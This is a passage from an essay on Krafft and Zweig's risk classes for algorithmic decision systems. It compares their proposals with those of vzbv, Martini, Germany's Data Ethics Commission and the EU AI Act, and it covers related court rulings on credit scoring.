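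And people had written the rules of this program. The training code for a learned system would not even contain the rules, so Krafft and Zweig have good reason to ask for the data, the training code and the model together.

Even with full access, inspectors would need a legal standard for equal treatment in online political advertising before they could judge what they found. A broadcaster can count the slots it gives each party, but online a party may choose to address only young voters, so an uneven distribution of its ads doesn't prove that the software is unfair.

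### Must the software be explainable?

Class 3 also restricts operators to explainable methods of machine learning, such as logistic regression or a single decision tree, and allows these only if the data don't contain too many characteristics. In the lender's formula, for instance, anyone can see how much a missed payment counts.

This restriction would exclude neural networks, which learn by adjusting very large numbers of internal values. Krafft and Zweig don't apply it consistently, since they also list a neural network's number of layers among the settings that a class 3 operator might disclose. In January 2019, they wrote that researchers agreed these networks could not produce explanations of their decisions, although some were trying to make networks explainable after training. By 2020, Krafft and colleagues were more cautious, writing that a neural network's results may be much harder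 to trace than those of a logistic regression.

The 2019 statement is now out of date, because researchers have developed many methods for explaining a trained network's results. Some estimate how much each piece of information contributed to a result. Others build a simpler model that imitates the network. To explain why a network refused a loan, such a method might change the applicant's details slightly, record the new results and fit a simple formula to them. The formula could then show that missed payments mattered most for this applicant.

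But the formula is only an approximation and may be wrong about other applicants. If it matched the network in every case, the lender could use the formula instead. An approximate explanation may be enough for a customer who wants to know what to improve, but it is weaker evidence for an inspector who has to establish that a system treats all parties equally. So there is still an argument for simple methods in class 3, though it no longer depends on the claim that neural networks can't be explained.

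The restriction would be expensive for large platforms. In 2016, Google employees described YouTube's use of neural networks for recommendations. A platform that used similar technology to choose election advertisements would have to replace it, however well it performed in tests. Krafft and Zweig don't discuss how much accuracy the platform might lose.

### Class 4: no learning systems

In class 4, the risk is so high that operators should not use learning systems at all. In their summary of the classes, Krafft and Zweig allow an exception for systems with a provable overall benefit that outweighs the risk. They don't repeat the exception in the section on class 4. There they write that society has to discuss which systems it wants and may need new democratic procedures to decide. They also ask who should make these decisions and what training and information those people would need.

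Class 4 would be a ban without the exception, which lets an operator try to prove that its system does more good than harm. Somebody then has to decide what counts as proof. The operator would presumably also have to meet the duties of class 3, since the classes are cumulative, but Krafft and Zweig don't say so explicitly.

The section's wording also leaves a gap, because its heading rules out ADM systems in general but its text mentions only learning ones. A state could write the rules of a citizen score by hand and do just as much harm with it.

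## The recommendations and their reception in Germany

Krafft and Zweig's first recommendation is to test the risk matrix before creating the legal basis for its duties. In the workshops they propose, participants would also settle questions that the five classes leave open, such as who should receive which information and who may use a system's test interface. At the end, the participants would check whether five is still the right number of classes.

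The workshops would also place human decisions on the matrix and look at the rules that already govern them. This would be useful because software that selects tenants may look less dangerous when compared with how landlords choose tenants without it.

Krafft and Zweig also advise companies to voluntarily disclose as much as possible, partly to build trust. A company with a dangerous system has little reason to do so, since the facts would only confirm its high rating.

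On 2 May 2019, vzbv published its own demands and cited the report for several of them. The federation adopted the idea of rising classes, along with black-box tests, recalculated quality figures and, for the riskier systems, inspection of the data and the learning procedure. It also wanted operators to hand over working code with enough documentation for an inspector to assess it, citing Krafft and Zweig's warning about unreadable code.

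On some other points the federation followed its legal adviser, Mario Martini, a professor of administrative law in Speyer, and on others it followed neither adviser. In his parallel report, *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, Martini (2019) also wanted stricter duties for riskier systems, but he started from fundamental rights and from what German and EU law would allow.

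### Approval before use

Krafft and Zweig reject the idea of an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the inspection associations that check whether German cars are roadworthy. Nobody can assess and release an ADM system without knowing its social setting, whereas a car inspector can judge a car's brakes without knowing where the owner drives.

This is a convincing argument against a general seal of approval, but it doesn't rule out approval for a specific use, because an inspector could examine cancer-detection software together with the clinics that will use it. vzbv wanted this narrower approval in especially sensitive fields, such as health and automated driving.

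Martini thought approval before market entry would usually go too far, because the paperwork could hold back useful products. He saw a case for it where the state allocates university places or social benefits, and where software could cause serious harm, as in a care robot. He also considered it for systems with a large effect on elections or public opinion. Software that chooses election advertisements might therefore need approval under Martini's scheme, whereas Krafft and Zweig would let inspectors examine its inner workings but would not require approval before it entered the market.

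Approval can also become outdated when a system's use changes. The federation therefore wanted operators of relevant systems to keep checking that they comply with the law, especially if the software continues to learn.

vzbv also supported certificates, and wanted the law to be able to make them compulsory for especially risky uses. It warned that consumers lose their bearings when a market fills up with certificates that rest on obscure standards. Private bodies with official powers, such as the TÜV, could carry out the certification and other inspections.

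vzbv cites Martini for this last idea, but he recommends it only to a limited extent or in particular areas. Private inspectors would see trade secrets, so the law would have to protect companies against leaks. vzbv was thus more enthusiastic about the TÜV idea than either expert it had hired.

### Who inspects, and how much they may see

In Krafft and Zweig's scheme, a system's risk class determines how thoroughly inspectors may examine it. vzbv proposed that an operator's routine duties should still rise with the risk, but that the authorities should have the power to inspect any system completely, whatever its class.

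The federation uses a spam filter as its example of a low-risk system. The operator would not have to explain how the filter works, and nobody would monitor it. But if there were good reason to suspect that it kept discarding urgent emails and causing harm, an authority could examine its inner workings.

Inspectors could therefore investigate suspicions about class 0 systems from the inside and check an operator's accuracy figure in class 1. This would make the rules somewhat less proportionate, although a power that an authority seldom uses burdens companies less than a permanent duty.

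Krafft and Zweig supported giving these powers to an agency, as GI and the SVRV had proposed. It would mainly oversee disclosure and carry out some of the checks. Consumer organisations and specialised NGOs could help. The federation preferred to leave enforcement with the existing regulators and give them a technical support unit, an idea it quotes directly from Martini.

Martini rejected a single algorithm authority for practical and constitutional reasons. Its staff would need to know competition, data protection and discrimination law, which different bodies now enforce. The German states carry out most federal laws, and EU law guarantees independent data protection authorities, so a new federal body could not simply take over their work. A support unit would avoid this conflict. Martini compared it to the Federal Office for Information Security and suggested it could develop technical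 standards and send specialist teams to help with inspections.

He also wanted to reserve the test interface for public authorities. Outsiders who ran deep tests could learn trade secrets or disrupt the system, and there were no agreed standards for judging whether a test had found a real fault. But he knew that working without access had limits. In the OpenSCHUFA project, volunteers had donated data so that researchers could investigate Schufa's credit scores, but the project soon had difficulties because the data were too few and too uniform.

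As a compromise, Martini proposed that recognised consumer associations should be able to force an authority to run a test. They would have to present signs of unlawful practice and show that they couldn't do their job properly without the test.

vzbv likewise asked for interfaces for the authorities, and for seats for consumer representatives on advisory boards. This is a surprisingly modest request from a consumer federation, given that Krafft and Zweig had left open who should have access. An advisory board can press for a test, but its members can't run one themselves.

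### Which systems count as risky

The federation wanted lawmakers to decide in advance which systems need regulation. Lawmakers would apply a set of criteria to draw up two revisable lists, one of relevant uses and one of irrelevant uses. Companies would then know roughly whether their systems needed regulation, which they can't determine from the matrix alone.

Both the lists and most of the criteria came from Martini. He asks how many people a system affects, which fundamental rights are at stake and whether the system uses sensitive data, such as health data. He also asks whether a company can shut people out of an important part of life. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had used this test in a case about football stadium bans. Martini applies it to the large credit agencies, since a bad score can make it hard to get a flat or a phone contract.

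The stadium test resembles Krafft and Zweig's second axis, because it depends on whether people have alternatives. The two reports differ more on harm. Martini defines risk as the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, so a 1% chance of losing €50,000 is the same risk as a 50% chance of losing €1,000 (€500 in both cases). Krafft and Zweig's harm axis does not include probability separately, so the rare but larger loss would count for more.

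Few harms have a price or a known probability, and Martini accepts that setting any threshold also requires value judgements. His examples show that the assessment of a system depends on how its use is described. He groups Facebook's start page with Netflix suggestions as entertainment software, while Krafft and Zweig judge the same feed as a source of news.

vzbv saw that lists could fall behind when a system or its use changes. If there were good reason to suspect a serious risk from an unlisted system, its operator would have to assess the possible consequences, and the system could then count as relevant after all.

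### The example of a voice assistant

Of the federation's examples, the voice assistant, such as Alexa or Siri, is the most useful because it falls in the middle. An assistant might steer users towards slightly more expensive sellers, by mistake or because the sellers pay for it. Each user would lose very little, but if the assistant added one euro to each of ten million purchases, consumers would lose €10 million in total.

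Competition might not stop this. Users have spent time training their assistant, and some assistants come with the device's operating system, so switching is a nuisance. People may also get used to the recommendations and not notice that their preferences are changing.

vzbv classed the assistant as a medium risk. The company would have to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, publish an assessment of the consequences, document the system and provide a test interface. An authority could then check, for instance, whether prices varied with a customer's age or gender. The assistant would not need approval before going on sale, because it has so many uses and an authority could inspect it on suspicion. Assistants for sensitive purposes, such as health advice, might still need approval.

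The example also shows a weakness in relying on existing regulators. No single authority was responsible for voice assistants. The competition authority could act on breaches of competition law, but suspected discrimination fell to the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, which had no power to inspect systems or enforce the law. A support unit would be of little help to an agency that can't demand access. The federation therefore also asked lawmakers to look for such gaps and close them.

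### Explaining a refusal

The federation was more optimistic than Krafft and Zweig about explaining neural networks, at least to individual consumers. It recommended counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, and pointed out that these also work for neural networks.

In the earlier loan example, an applicant with three missed payments and two other loans was well above the lender's 20% limit. With one missed payment instead of three, she would get the loan. The lender can find this out by changing her details and running the software again, without understanding how the software works.

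But several answers can be correct. Two missed payments and no other loans would also bring her just under 20%, so the lender can choose which explanation to give. Counterfactuals, like other explanations of single decisions, help the customer more than the inspector.

### The Data Ethics Commission

The federal government had set up a Data Ethics Commission in July 2018, with members from business, academia and civil society, including Martini and vzbv. In October 2019 the commission recommended regulating algorithmic systems in five classes, according to the harm they could do. vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020) summarises the main recommendations and rates what had become of them.

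Like Krafft and Zweig, the commission judges a system in its social setting, and its scheme has a similar number of classes. At the top level, the commission would allow bans on systems that could do unacceptable harm, such as certain autonomous weapons. The intermediate levels differ. The commission suggested approval procedures from its third level up and a live interface for continuous supervision from its fourth. Krafft and Zweig have no approval stage, and they require a test interface as early as class 1.

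Krafft and Zweig's ideas could easily have reached the commission through vzbv, which had paid for their report and cited it. But shared members and the same number of classes don't prove that the commission took its scheme from Krafft and Zweig. Martini had also proposed graded duties, and the commission's recommendation of a competence centre to support existing regulators is much closer to his report than to theirs.

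In April 2020, vzbv complained that the government had no visible plans for this competence centre. The delay is notable because Germany could have set up a support unit straight away, as Martini had pointed out a year earlier. It could not introduce most of the new duties alone, since EU data protection law left little room for national additions. For the same reason, the single general law that Krafft and Zweig called for would have to come mainly from the EU.

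vzbv was no happier with Brussels. In February 2020 the European Commission had proposed special rules for high-risk AI, and the federation judged that this hardly put the five-class recommendation into practice. A system would count as either high-risk or not, with nothing in between, and only uses in certain sectors could qualify. The federation worried about cases outside these sectors, for example if an analysis of somebody's social media posts decided whether they could use an online marketplace.

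It suspected that both governments were under strong pressure from business. Businesses in these debates worried mainly about cost and secrecy, and Martini took both concerns seriously. He wanted to spare small companies needless paperwork, and he feared that strict national rules would drive digital companies to other EU countries. To protect trade secrets, he and vzbv proposed closed proceedings in which only people bound to confidentiality would see the sensitive material. The federation added that regulation could help companies, since people distrust these systems partly because outsiders can't tell whether they obey the law.

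The AI Ethics Impact Group made more direct use of the matrix in 2020, in a framework for putting ethical principles into practice. The group proposed a label that would rate AI systems on qualities such as transparency and privacy, and it used a version of the matrix to judge how strict the requirements should be for a given use. Zweig's lab belonged to the group, so the framework is clear evidence that the matrix was taken up, but not that it had independent approval.

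### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses overlaps only partly with Krafft and Zweig's higher classes.

| Use | Krafft and Zweig | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing recommendations | Class 0 | Not on the high-risk list |
| Google search, for filter bubbles | Class 1 | Not on the high-risk list |
| Facebook's news feed | Class 2 | Not on the high-risk list |
| StepStone's choice of job advertisements | Class 2 | High-risk |
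| Software that chooses who sees election advertisements | Class 3 | High-risk if its purpose is to influence votes |
| Citizen score | Red corner of the matrix | Banned if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |

The most striking difference is the news feed, which falls instead under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. That law requires very large platforms to assess risks to society and give approved researchers access to data. Krafft and Zweig had put the feed in class 2 because such access was lacking.

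The two schemes also differ in who classifies a system. Krafft and Zweig proposed workshops, while the AI Act relies on a list drawn up by lawmakers, much as vzbv had suggested, and the provider determines whether its system is on the list. A provider can also conclude that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow preparatory task, but it must document this conclusion and authorities can overrule it. This exception excludes systems that profile people, including many of the scoring systems that concerned Krafft and Zweig.

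Providers of high-risk systems must give their business customers instructions that include the system's accuracy, and enter basic details in an EU database that is largely public. Authorities can demand the technical documentation and the training data, and under stricter conditions the source code. This access is roughly what Krafft and Zweig reserved for class 3. The Act extends it to all high-risk systems, but does not restrict any of them to simple, explainable methods.

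Most providers of systems on the list check their own compliance, so the Act has not created a general Algorithmen-TÜV. Independent bodies do assess some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside testing, such as many medical devices.

vzbv has long complained that EU data protection law restricts only decisions that rest solely on automated processing. It wanted to extend the restriction to decisions that are mostly automated, such as loans that a clerk approves only as a formality. Martini had doubts about widening the restriction and preferred quality standards for the scores themselves. Consumers have gained more on this issue from the courts. In December 2023, in a case about Schufa, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a clerk's final approval no longer exempts the score from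 the restriction.

In February 2025 the court decided the case of an Austrian woman who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract. It ruled that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company could, for example, give a counterfactual explanation by telling her how different data would have changed the result. If it believed the information contained trade secrets, it had to show them to the authority or court, which would decide how much she could see.
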